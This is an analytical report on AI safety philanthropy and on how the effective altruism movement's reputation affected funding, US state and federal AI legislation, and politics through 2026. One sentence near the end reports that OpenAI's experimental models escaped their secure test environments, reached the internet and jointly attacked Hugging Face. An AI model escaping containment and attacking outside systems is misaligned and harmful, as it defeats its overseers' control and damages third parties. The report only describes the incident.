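Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, began funding AI safety in 2015, when very few philanthropists were thinking seriously about the risks, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving reports that its AI safety funding totalled $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects the total to exceed $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. Its largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research.

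Bad publicity has not deterred these donors, who already belonged to the movement or sympathised with it. Stigma is more likely to affect funders who can choose whether to associate with the movement.

#### Governments

In 2023 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) invited proposals for research on AI systems that stay safe in extreme or unexpected conditions. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* described the programme as a partnership with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million. NSF gave $10.9 million to 11 university projects, most of them on subjects such as self-driving cars, robots and power grids. NSF was willing to publicly name the movement's main funder as its partner only a year after FTX collapsed. It helped that NSF could justify the research by the needs of healthcare, commerce and transport.

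The Trump administration has started a programme on some of the same problems without these partners. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for research on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), controlling AI systems and making them resistant to attack. DARPA (2026), the Pentagon's research agency, cites that instruction as the basis for AI Forge, which it prepared at a January 2026 workshop with eight leading AI companies. NSF's *AI Forge* says the programme is "for national security". Govly's *DARPA AI Forge Program* (2026) summarises a notice offering universities between $750,000 and $3 million per project for up to a year.

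Coefficient Giving credits its grantee Redwood Research with pioneering "AI control", the study of how to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm. DARPA may use the phrase more broadly in its programme, but the government is now paying for a line of research that the movement supported first, while some of its officials denounce the movement. It has also advertised to the people who do that research, with a call for ideas on LessWrong titled *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*.

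Britain uses the safety community's own term, "alignment", in its funding. Its AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million and later announced a total of £27 million for 60 projects. OpenAI provided £5.6 million of this, according to Government Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join AI Alignment project*. The institute's *The Alignment Project* also lists Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon, Schmidt Sciences and public bodies from Canada and Australia among the backers. It says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026. In August 2026, Coefficient Giving committed about ten times the Alignment Project's total.

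#### Other foundations

Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, is one of the few large foundations outside the movement that fund work under the name "AI safety". It gave about $10 million in 2025.

Most of the older American foundations interested in AI have chosen a different agenda. In October 2025, ten of them, including Ford, MacArthur and Mellon, promised $500 million over five years to the Humanity AI initiative. MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI commits $500 million to build a people-centered future for AI* describes work on democracy, education, labour, the arts and security. Omidyar Network's *Humanity AI launches $500 million commitment to mobilize civil society* (2025) says the aim is to give people "beyond Silicon Valley" a stake in AI's future. The first recipients included DAIR, the institute of Timnit Gebru, a critic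 of effective altruism, according to Causeartist's *Humanity AI awards $18M to shape AI for the public good*.

#### AI companies and their staff

The largest new sums may come from people who became rich by building AI. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 at a price that valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at that price, and many of its 5,300 employees have become wealthy too. If the co-founders spent 1% of their pledge on AI safety, they would match Coefficient Giving's 2026 budget. But AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) reports that many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until next spring, and nobody knows which causes they will choose.

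AI companies are creating their own charitable bodies. Olson (2026) reports in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that Anthropic will put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, while much of its safety research continues inside the company. The OpenAI Foundation owns about 26% of OpenAI, a stake worth roughly $130 billion.

Giving money away has not protected Anthropic from attacks over its connection with effective altruism. Taylor Budowich, a former White House official, publicised a 2010 blog post on choosing charities in which Dario Amodei called an adult's death "perhaps 2 or 3 times worse than an infant's death". Budowich presented this as one of the "insane beliefs" of Anthropic's people.

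### How concentrated is the money?

The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a guide for grant-seekers on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates what each major donor gave in 2025 and expected to give in 2026. Adding up its figures gives a rough measure of how concentrated the funding is.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1,000 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
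| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Six smaller funders | $29 million | At least $50 million |
| **Coefficient Giving's share** | **72%** | **56%** |

Coefficient's share in 2025 was about 70% if we use its own lower figure for that year. The totals may count some money twice because these funders also give to one another. The totals exclude undisclosed grants, government funding and companies' in-house research. Adding the British programme would lower Coefficient's share by only a few percentage points.

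The fall in Coefficient's share to 56% probably overstates how much the field has diversified. About half of the change comes from the OpenAI Foundation, whose estimated $250 million also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people. Without it, Coefficient's share in 2026 would be 65%. Most of the other funders in the table have roots in effective altruism or communities close to it. Those funders and Coefficient together account for about 85% of the expected money in 2026, down from more than 95% in 2025.

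Few people fund AI safety, and even fewer decide which grants to make. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post by Coefficient staff, says that roughly $1 billion of Coefficient's 2026 AI grants will come from Good Ventures, which is funded by one couple, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. The same staff also advise dozens of other AI safety donors, some of whom have billions to give. When new donors follow that advice, the field becomes less dependent on Moskovitz and Tuna's money but still relies as much on the judgement of Coefficient's staff.

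### Did the movement's money attract other funders or put them off?

Some outside funders have clearly joined. The NSF programme combined public and private money, and Coefficient directed more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2025, across all its causes. Many of Coefficient's leading grantees want only a minority of their income to come from any one source. For these grantees, a dollar from a new donor can allow Good Ventures to give another dollar, which gives outsiders a reason to join.

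But progress in AI was attracting funders at the same time. Britain set up its institute after ChatGPT alarmed ministers, and it could have done so without Coefficient's encouragement. The movement's contribution is easier to see in the supply of researchers those funders can now hire. In 2019 Coefficient gave $250,000 to a student project that became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The first cohort had five fellows. MATS now trains about 100 people at a time and reports that over 80% of its alumni work in the field, some of them at government institutes.

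Coefficient Giving, itself a funder, has acknowledged that the movement's money can be a handicap. Its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) explains that a policy group's sources of money affect its influence, so "right-of-center groups benefit from identifiably right-of-center funders" and European groups from European ones. It adds that some conservative groups doing useful work on AI may not suit Good Ventures. Either side can therefore avoid the other, and Good Ventures sometimes turns down a conservative group because of its own preferences, before the group has to decide whether to take the money.

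Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, confirms that some organisations want donors who share the politics of their other supporters. Lewars advises wealthy donors for a living and admits this is a conflict of interest, but has also seen the organisations' internal discussions.

Grantees who openly refuse money usually give a reason other than association with a controversial movement. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives (*Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*). It has also declined other donations "in order to maintain our actual and perceived impartiality". The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer, refuses money from leading AI companies and, for now, from their employees. Both organisations are avoiding ties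 to the companies they scrutinise. Tarbell accepts money from Coefficient, so it is evidently not avoiding effective altruism.

Whether other funders were distancing themselves is guesswork. Coefficient is missing from the Alignment Project's list of backers, but nobody has said that the British government kept it out, and Coefficient may have preferred to make its own grants. Defence agencies describe nearly everything they do as "national security", so DARPA's use of the term is weak evidence that it wanted to distance its programme from AI safety. The Humanity AI foundations may dislike effective altruism, but they had been supporting the arts, workers and civil rights for decades, which is enough to explain their choice of AI problems.

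No AI safety group seems to have said publicly that it refused a grant because of the donor's ties to effective altruism. Given how Kempner's scientists behaved, this is weak evidence that no group has refused one. An organisation that avoids a donor to protect its reputation has good reason not to announce it, and one that takes the money but hides it has even more reason to keep quiet.

### Did one group of donors decide the agenda?

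Critics argue that the movement decided which problems AI safety researchers would work on. Lewars describes strategy meetings at which organisations asked "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" One programme officer's decision can determine whether a group survives, and often no other funder could replace its main one.

Coefficient was slow to notice that more capable models had made technical safety research more productive, and it spent only $46 million on such research in 2024. After recognising the mistake, it spent $157 million in 2025. In the meantime, a smaller donor, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, had been paying for some of this research. The mistake would have mattered less if the field had had several funders of similar size.

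Critics and funders also disagree about which proposals get considered. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group that campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, says Coefficient will not fund it "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Elmore is a disappointed applicant, and a funder might reject a protest group for many other reasons. But donors do differ in which proposals they support. Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who pays for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, supports speed limits for AI, liability laws and off-switches. His fund expects to give about $30 million in 2026, roughly 3% of Coefficient's AI budget.

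Coefficient's defenders can reply that for years hardly anyone else would fund the work. This is largely true, and it explains why the movement had so much influence, but it doesn't show that the movement used that influence well. Coefficient has acknowledged that it holds "a concentrated share" of the money and has asked other donors to correct its blind spots. Lewars concedes that more funders would compete for the same few experienced staff, and that a harmful project most of them rejected could still go ahead if one funder backed it.

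The American and British governments later funded research on understanding and controlling AI models, much as Coefficient had, but neither programme pays for campaigns to halt AI development. This suggests that the technical part of the agenda appeals to people who have no interest in effective altruism. The evidence is not fully independent, though, because the officials consulted researchers in a field where Coefficient's grants had helped to train people.

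Bioethics is an encouraging precedent. In the same study that covered nanotechnology, Open Philanthropy estimated that philanthropists and other early funders spent $10–20 million on bioethics from the late 1960s through the 1970s. It judged that this spending probably played a major part in moving authority over medical ethics from doctors to a new profession. Government commissions and courts then treated bioethicists as the experts. But the money came from a federal agency and several well-known foundations, including Rockefeller, Kennedy and Russell Sage, so nobody could easily dismiss the field as one donor's project.

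Anthropic's new millionaires could give AI safety a similar variety of donors, but those donors may share many of the same opinions. Nearly 30 of its employees registered for an effective altruism conference in February 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, has acknowledged that its staff could become major donors to the non-profits that might review its safety claims. A group that wanted to remain a credible reviewer would have to refuse that money, and might then depend more on Coefficient. Coefficient is also connected to Anthropic, because Moskovitz was an early investor in the company. A spokesperson said that Moskovitz and Tuna had moved their stake into a non-profit in 2025 so that they would not personally profit from it.

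## How did legislators respond from 2023 to mid-2026?

The donors who paid for AI safety research also paid for people to advise Congress, and in late 2023 reporters began to investigate. In Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Bordelon (2023) reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy had effectively created the year before with nearly $3 million. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets outside organisations pay for such placements.

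Horizon fellows worked on AI or biosecurity for all three of the senators who were lieutenants on AI legislation to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader: the Democrat Martin Heinrich and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Another fellow had gone straight from OpenAI to the office of Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat who wanted to require companies to get a licence before working on advanced AI.

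Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called this a conflict of interest. Open Philanthropy had given money to OpenAI, and its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic, so the fellows might be helping to regulate companies with ties to their funder. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, worried more that Congress might get only "one shot" at AI and would waste it on "speculative science fiction" instead of addressing problems with systems already in use. He and Deborah Raji of Berkeley also feared that licences would protect the companies already in the lead.

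Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, replied that the programme did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or send them to particular offices. An Open Philanthropy spokesman said that strict rules for the most powerful models would cost OpenAI and Anthropic more than their smaller rivals. But Bordelon found a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy described people who shared its concern about global catastrophes as possible candidates, though it also said it valued ideological diversity.

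Stretton objected to who was paying. That isn't stigma, because the same objection would apply to a fellowship funded by a drug company. The "science fiction" criticism is closer to boundary work. Neither criticism seems to have worried the host offices much. Heinrich's and Blumenthal's spokespeople answered that the senators made their own decisions, and the Senate Commerce Committee had already hired its fellow permanently. Young's office came closest to distancing itself when it pointed out that its fellow worked mostly on biotechnology.

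### RAND and the Biden executive order

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI, whose fourth section required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their training and the results of their safety tests. In December Politico reported that RAND had helped to write the order. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023), a summary of that report, described the order as heavily influenced by effective altruism. In *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*, Schreckinger (2023) wrote in a Politico newsletter that much of the money in the debate over AI rules came from the movement's wealthy backers.

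RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, had told staff about its work on the order before Biden signed it, and a spokesman later described that work as initial recommendations for some provisions. Politico's reporting suggested a larger role, with RAND staff supplying "substantial" written drafts. Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist, had publicly made six recommendations to a Senate subcommittee in September, and the order reflected all of them. But in April he had also sent a licensing proposal to about 40 congressional staff, and then asked other recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND explained that the document was not final, but the request still made ordinary policy advice look secretive.

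Open Philanthropy's grants to RAND that year included a gift of $10.5 million that RAND's chief executive, Matheny, could spend as he chose. Open Philanthropy says he put some of it into RAND's graduate school and a centre for China studies. That makes it less likely that the donor dictated RAND's advice, though a donor who already agreed with Matheny would not need to dictate it.

The Republican and Democratic leaders of the House Science Committee were meanwhile worried about RAND for another reason. In December 2023 they wrote to NIST, the standards agency that was setting up the US AI Safety Institute. *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, another Politico story, reported that they were alarmed by a plan NIST staff had described to the committee on 2 November. The agency meant to give AI safety grants to two outside groups, with no apparent competition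 or public notice. NIST then failed to mention the plan at a public meeting that month or at a briefing for congressional staff in December. In a footnote to their letter, the members cited a RAND report on AI and biological weapons as a worrying example of research without academic peer review.

These are good objections to any grant. The members' next actions suggest they were sincere. In February 2024, three of the letter's signers, Haley Stevens, Jay Obernolte and Zoe Lofgren, joined other representatives of both parties in requesting an additional $10 million to establish the same institute (Office of Rep. Haley Stevens, *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership*, 2024). Young, Heinrich, Rounds and Maria Cantwell had already made the same request in the Senate (Nextgov, *Lawmakers request extra $10M for NIST AI research*, 2024). They wanted the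 government to do safety research and to make outsiders compete for its money.

Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, used the Politico stories differently. In a letter to Matheny that September (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), he demanded records of RAND's part in the executive order. He wrongly called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies"; its money came from a Facebook fortune. He mentioned effective altruism only in passing. His main charge was that Biden officials wanted to control speech and that RAND had helped them by studying misinformation.

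Raji had complained that the movement was distracting Congress from problems such as misinformation, while Cruz was attacking RAND for working on misinformation. Both could use the same reporting because it gave names and sums of money that fitted either argument. Cruz objected more to RAND's association with Biden than to its association with effective altruists.

### California's SB 1047

California's SB 1047, introduced in February 2024 by Democratic state senator Scott Wiener, was the most direct test of the movement's reputation. The bill applied to AI models that used a very large amount of computing power and cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have to test these models for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make weapons of mass destruction or attack power grids, be able to shut them down, and pay for yearly audits. They could not release a model that posed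 an "unreasonable risk" of "critical harm".

The bill's ties to effective altruism were easy to find. One official co-sponsor was the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, the group behind the 2023 statement on extinction. Open Philanthropy funded the centre. *The Past and Future of AI Safety*, a hostile account published by From the New World, put that funding at nearly $10 million and claimed that the centre and its director, Dan Hendrycks, had drafted the bill "in all but name".

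Opponents used the bill's links to the movement against it. *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) reports that when someone posted a list of the bill's supporters with links to the movement, Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, replied, "EA just doing EA things". Pirate Wires' *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047* said that "doomers" led almost all the groups then working on AI policy. Supporters tried to separate the bill from the movement's reputation. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer for the co-sponsor, told KQED that people could support the bill without finding it plausible that an AI would wake up and kill everyone, because hackers might use AI to take down infrastructure.

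Most of the organised opposition, however, was to the bill's contents. Developers objected that they could be liable for what customers did with a model after modifying it, a particular problem for companies that publish their models for anyone to use. The eminent AI researchers Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun opposed the bill. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, a company that hosts such models, supported making developers accountable but thought the drafters had misunderstood who trains large models, because universities and charities also do. The trade group NetChoice, in *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), called the harms the bill was meant to prevent "entirely theoretical".

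Lofgren also opposed the bill. In a letter to Wiener, quoted by CalChamber (2024), California's chamber of commerce, she wrote that the bill was "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" and relied on safety standards that did not yet exist. Government Technology reported that she then joined Ro Khanna, Anna Eshoo, Scott Peters and other House Democrats from California in asking the governor to veto it. Lofgren had just asked Congress to fund an AI safety institute, so she was not hostile to the subject. Her district is in Silicon Valley, which gave her another reason to listen to the companies.

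The legislature passed the bill anyway. The state Senate had approved it by 32 votes to 1 in May. Wiener then dropped a proposed new regulator and the penalty of perjury for false statements, and at the end of August the Assembly approved the amended bill by 48 to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Senate votes against the bill rose from one to nine even though it had been weakened. The summer's campaign had evidently persuaded some senators, but the votes can't show whether they were persuaded by the argument about liability or the one about effective altruists.

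Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) did not mention the movement. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that "Safety protocols must be adopted." His main objections were that covering only the largest models might give people a false sense of security about smaller ones that could be just as dangerous, and that the bill would impose strict rules on a large model even when people used it for something trivial. He appointed Li and other experts to advise on a replacement.

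### What changed in SB 53

Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. It requires developers of the largest models to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state. The law also protects employees who reveal dangers, and lets the attorney general seek a civil penalty from companies that don't comply, according to the Office of the Governor of California (2025). It doesn't require models to pass a test before release. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. SB 1047 would have set the maximum at a tenth of the cost of the computing power used in training, which would have been at least $10 million.

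In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (2025), Newsom wrote that the law would help the state monitor and respond to safety incidents. His office's announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), stressed innovation as much as safety.

SB 53 had equally close ties to the movement. Encode, a youth-led group that had also sponsored SB 1047 and had since hired Calvin, co-sponsored the bill. So did the Secure AI Project, co-founded by Nick Beckstead, who had run FTX's philanthropic fund until the exchange collapsed. If Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 because of its ties to the movement, he had at least as much reason to veto SB 53.

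Newsom's stated reasons also do not fully explain why he vetoed SB 1047 but signed SB 53. His two main objections to SB 1047 were that it singled out the largest models and ignored how people used them, and both apply to SB 53. The best explanation is that Wiener had made the law much easier for companies to obey. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) listed Google, Meta and OpenAI as opponents of SB 1047, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it. SB 53 met far less resistance, and Anthropic endorsed it outright.

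A different messenger may also have helped. In June 2025 the experts Newsom had appointed recommended more transparency, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, and Wiener based his new bill on their advice. Newsom could therefore sign a law on catastrophic risk and credit Li, a well-known opponent of SB 1047 who was one of the three leaders of the experts' work. But Li's group had recommended a milder kind of law, so the case does not show that Newsom would have accepted SB 1047 from Li.

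### New York and Washington

In New York, Assembly member Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the RAISE Act, which the legislature passed by large majorities in June 2025. Bores had worked as a software engineer and did not come from the movement, though AI safety groups supported the bill. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. The New York law requires companies to report a serious safety incident within 72 hours.

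By then the companies' allies were trying to stop states from regulating AI at all. Federal law can override state law, a power called *pre-emption*. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill containing a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. Cruz championed the ban in the Senate, but on 1 July senators voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, led the effort to remove it because she wanted states to be able to protect children online and musicians from AI imitations. Later that year, an attempt to add similar language to the annual defence bill failed.

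President Trump then signed an executive order in December telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework that, according to AIP, urged Congress to replace a "patchwork of conflicting state laws" with national rules.

| Measure | Sponsors' ties to effective altruism | Did opponents use the ties? | Substance | Outcome | Official reason |
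|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Strong: a co-sponsor's parent group had Open Philanthropy funding | Yes, often | Testing, audits, shutdown ability, no release of unreasonably dangerous models | Vetoed, September 2024 | Ignored small models and how people use large ones |
| California SB 53 | Strong: a co-sponsor's founder had run FTX's charitable fund | Less than before | Published safety plans, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Signed, September 2025 | Protects the public while helping the industry grow |
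| New York RAISE Act | Weak for its author; safety groups supported it | Their main argument was a patchwork of state laws | Safety plans and rapid incident reports | Signed with amendments, December 2025 | Matches California's law in the absence of a federal one |
| Ten-year ban on state AI laws | None | Not applicable | Would have stopped states enforcing most AI laws | Senate removed it 99–1, July 2025 | States need to protect children and artists |
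| White House framework | None | Not applicable | One national set of rules | Sent to Congress, March 2026 | Avoids conflicting state laws |

The content of the bills explains this record better than their ties to the movement do. Two bills with close ties reached the same governor, and he signed the one that required less of companies. The proposed ban on state AI laws had no such ties and was supported by rich companies, but senators rejected it almost unanimously because members of both parties wanted to keep their own states' AI laws.

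Association with the movement may still have affected the bills before they reached a vote. Anyone drafting SB 53 knew how opponents had treated SB 1047, and a sponsor with a better reputation might have been able to keep the audits. Nobody outside the negotiations can say how much Wiener gave up because of this association and how much because the companies would have fought those provisions whoever proposed them.

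### Attacks under the Trump administration

Horizon came under attack again in the autumn of 2025, this time from the right. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* repeated Stretton's 2023 criticism but focused on limits on selling advanced chips to China, which many effective altruists support. Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who had hosted a Horizon fellow, had introduced the GAIN AI Act to give American customers priority over foreign buyers for the best chips. Banks's office did not answer when asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill.

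The article also contained evidence against its headline. A source close to Horizon told the newspaper that the fellows disagreed about export controls and effective altruism, and some had published essays criticising apocalyptic arguments about AI. Two years after the Politico story, Horizon counted nine placements in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, had recruited Horizon fellows too. Banks had many reasons unrelated to AI safety for wanting to keep chips from China. Nvidia, which makes the chips, opposed his bill, and Congress left it out of the final defence law.

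Another Washington Examiner article, *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (April 2026), described how Matheny, RAND's chief executive, had brought in Ben Buchanan while working in the Biden White House. Buchanan came from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which Matheny had founded with Open Philanthropy's money. He went on to help design the limits on chip exports, a policy that Anthropic later supported. The documents showed that Georgetown had kept paying Buchanan's salary and that the federal government had reimbursed it every month. Buchanan replied that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff, and that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The newspaper acknowledged that donors often support people who already agree with them.

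#### David Sacks and Anthropic

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised Trump on AI, was the administration's most prominent critic of AI safety. On 14 October 2025, in reply to a post by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, he accused the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). *Regulatory capture* means that a company gets rules written for its own benefit. Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups.

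The Decoder reported in *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* that Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas. A week later Dario Amodei published a longer rebuttal that presented the company's views as close to those of Vice President JD Vance. Reid Hoffman, a founder of LinkedIn and a major Democratic donor, took Anthropic's side (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). His support may have both helped and hurt the company, which was trying to show Republicans that it was not partisan.

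Sacks's charge concerned money, so someone could believe it without having heard of effective altruism. It was partly plausible, because Anthropic already published safety plans and a law requiring them would cost it less than a rival that did not. But SB 53's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, which excludes nearly every start-up. Anthropic had also been reluctant to support SB 1047, the best-known state bill. In June 2024 Amodei thought its regulation was premature, and the company came round only after Wiener amended the bill. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a supporter's account, found it amusing that opponents had called the bill a plot by big AI companies when three of the biggest were fighting it.

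#### Money in the 2026 elections

Both sides also prepared to spend on elections. In August 2025 investors at Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future with more than $100 million. It is a *super PAC*, a committee that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. It wanted light national rules and opposed state laws such as the RAISE Act. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, set up a rival network, Public First, to support candidates who favour AI safeguards. Anthropic gave Public First $20 million in February 2026.

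Leading the Future chose Bores as its first target when he ran for Congress in Manhattan. Its advertisements attacked him over his former job at Palantir, a data company that works for the immigration authorities. Its well-funded professional campaigners had apparently concluded that Democratic voters cared more about immigration raids than about AI or effective altruism. The Democratic primary in June is therefore a poor test of whether the effective altruism label loses votes, because most voters heard about something else. The money may have influenced other politicians more, since a legislator thinking of sponsoring a similar bill could see that they might be attacked too. The Revolving Door Project, a left-wing group that monitors corporate influence, described the industry as "flexing" its war chest to deter legislators, at a time when most Americans were worried about AI and wanted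 strong regulation.

### Politicians who wanted rules anyway

Some of the firmest supporters of AI rules were clearly not effective altruists. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, joined Blumenthal's licensing plan in 2023. In September 2025 the two senators introduced a bill that would require developers to submit advanced AI systems to the Department of Energy for testing, including tests for loss of human control. That same month Hawley told a conservative conference that transhumanism, the movement from which modern AI safety grew, was incompatible with American values. He could accept the warning about AI despite despising many of the people who first gave it, because he presented AI as a threat from powerful companies to workers and families.

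Testimony persuaded Mitt Romney, then a Republican senator from Utah, more directly. After hearing Alstott and other witnesses in 2023, he said their testimony "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". Alstott's ties to the movement did not stop Romney from listening. In the House, Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, became perhaps his party's most active member on AI safety. *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer* (Irwin, 2026) reported that he was recruiting a fellow to work only on AI. Moran would choose the fellow himself, which avoids the complaint about Horizon.

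The most surprising evidence came from the Trump administration, which had revoked Biden's executive order on AI on Trump's first day back in office. By May 2026, officials were discussing a formal government review of new models before release, similar to the one Britain was developing, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Kevin Hassett, one of Trump's economic advisers, said on television that companies might have to prove their models safe, "just like an FDA drug", as Encode noted approvingly. Such a requirement would have gone further than Biden's order, which required companies to report their tests but not to wait for approval.

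Officials were then meeting companies about Mythos, an Anthropic model, and other systems that could be dangerous in the hands of hackers. The people who had been calling for such tests since 2023 had not become more popular with Republicans, but the evidence had changed, and officials responded to it. This is what one would expect if doubts about the danger had been a larger obstacle than dislike of the advocates. But the officials were responding to cyberattacks, which frighten people who have never worried about extinction, and considering a review is much easier than imposing one. By Forlini's account, their colleagues were denouncing effective altruism by name four months later.

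### Britain and the European Union

The movement was closer to power in Britain than in Washington. In 2023 Bordelon wrote that researchers affiliated with it largely dominated British efforts to regulate advanced AI. The Conservative government nevertheless hosted the first international AI safety summit and founded a testing institute, which Labour kept after winning the 2024 election. Labour also promised binding rules for the most powerful models in 2024, but then repeatedly postponed the bill, largely to avoid discouraging investment and to stay aligned with the United States.

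The European Union went furthest with its AI Act, which has been in force since August 2024 and requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The accompanying code of practice, which Yoshua Bengio helped to draft, lists loss of control among these risks. American companies and some European governments fought hard over these rules, but argued mostly about competitiveness and red tape.

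The label "effective altruist" therefore seems to have mattered less in Europe, although the evidence is thinner than for the United States. One likely reason is that neither of Britain's main parties had made opposition to AI safety part of its identity, so attacking the movement won few votes. The European Union was also used to regulating products before they caused harm, and officials could treat a dangerous model much like a dangerous chemical. Britain's example shows that a government can welcome the movement's advisers, pay for its research and still decide that a law would cost too much.

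## What happened when the US government attacked effective altruism by name?

In September 2026, Trump administration officials told a national audience that effective altruism was behind the warnings about AI, and that Americans should distrust it. This was a rough test of how much association with the movement hurts efforts to address AI risk. If it hurts them as much as some people in AI safety fear, belief that AI is dangerous should have fallen, at least among voters who trust the president, and new AI rules should have become less likely.

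On 27 February, more than six months before the September attacks, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of using the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism to strong-arm the military. Peacock (2026), *Pete Hegseth declares Anthropic a supply-chain risk*, reproduces the statement. Hegseth wanted unrestricted use of the company's models for every lawful purpose. Forlini quotes the statement alongside the September attacks, but it concerned Anthropic's terms as a supplier, not the danger of losing control of AI.

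### From a resignation to a campaign

Many people were already uneasy about AI when September began. OpenAI had reported that experimental models broke out of their secure test environments, reached the internet and worked together to attack Hugging Face, according to an AFP story in RTL Today, *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI 185: Preference Cascade* that people had already started to admit they thought AI might kill everyone.

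On Tuesday 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. Coxon had spent three years there and at OpenAI, and wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon's complaint was that the companies' safety work could not withstand competition, not that it was fake. Researchers who saw the hazards kept working because they believed a rival would move faster if they stopped. The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed, put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10%, and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence.

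On Saturday 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay asking the leading American AI companies to cooperate in slowing AI development. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis soon made similar calls. Trump responded on Sunday by describing people who wanted to slow AI down as a negative force.

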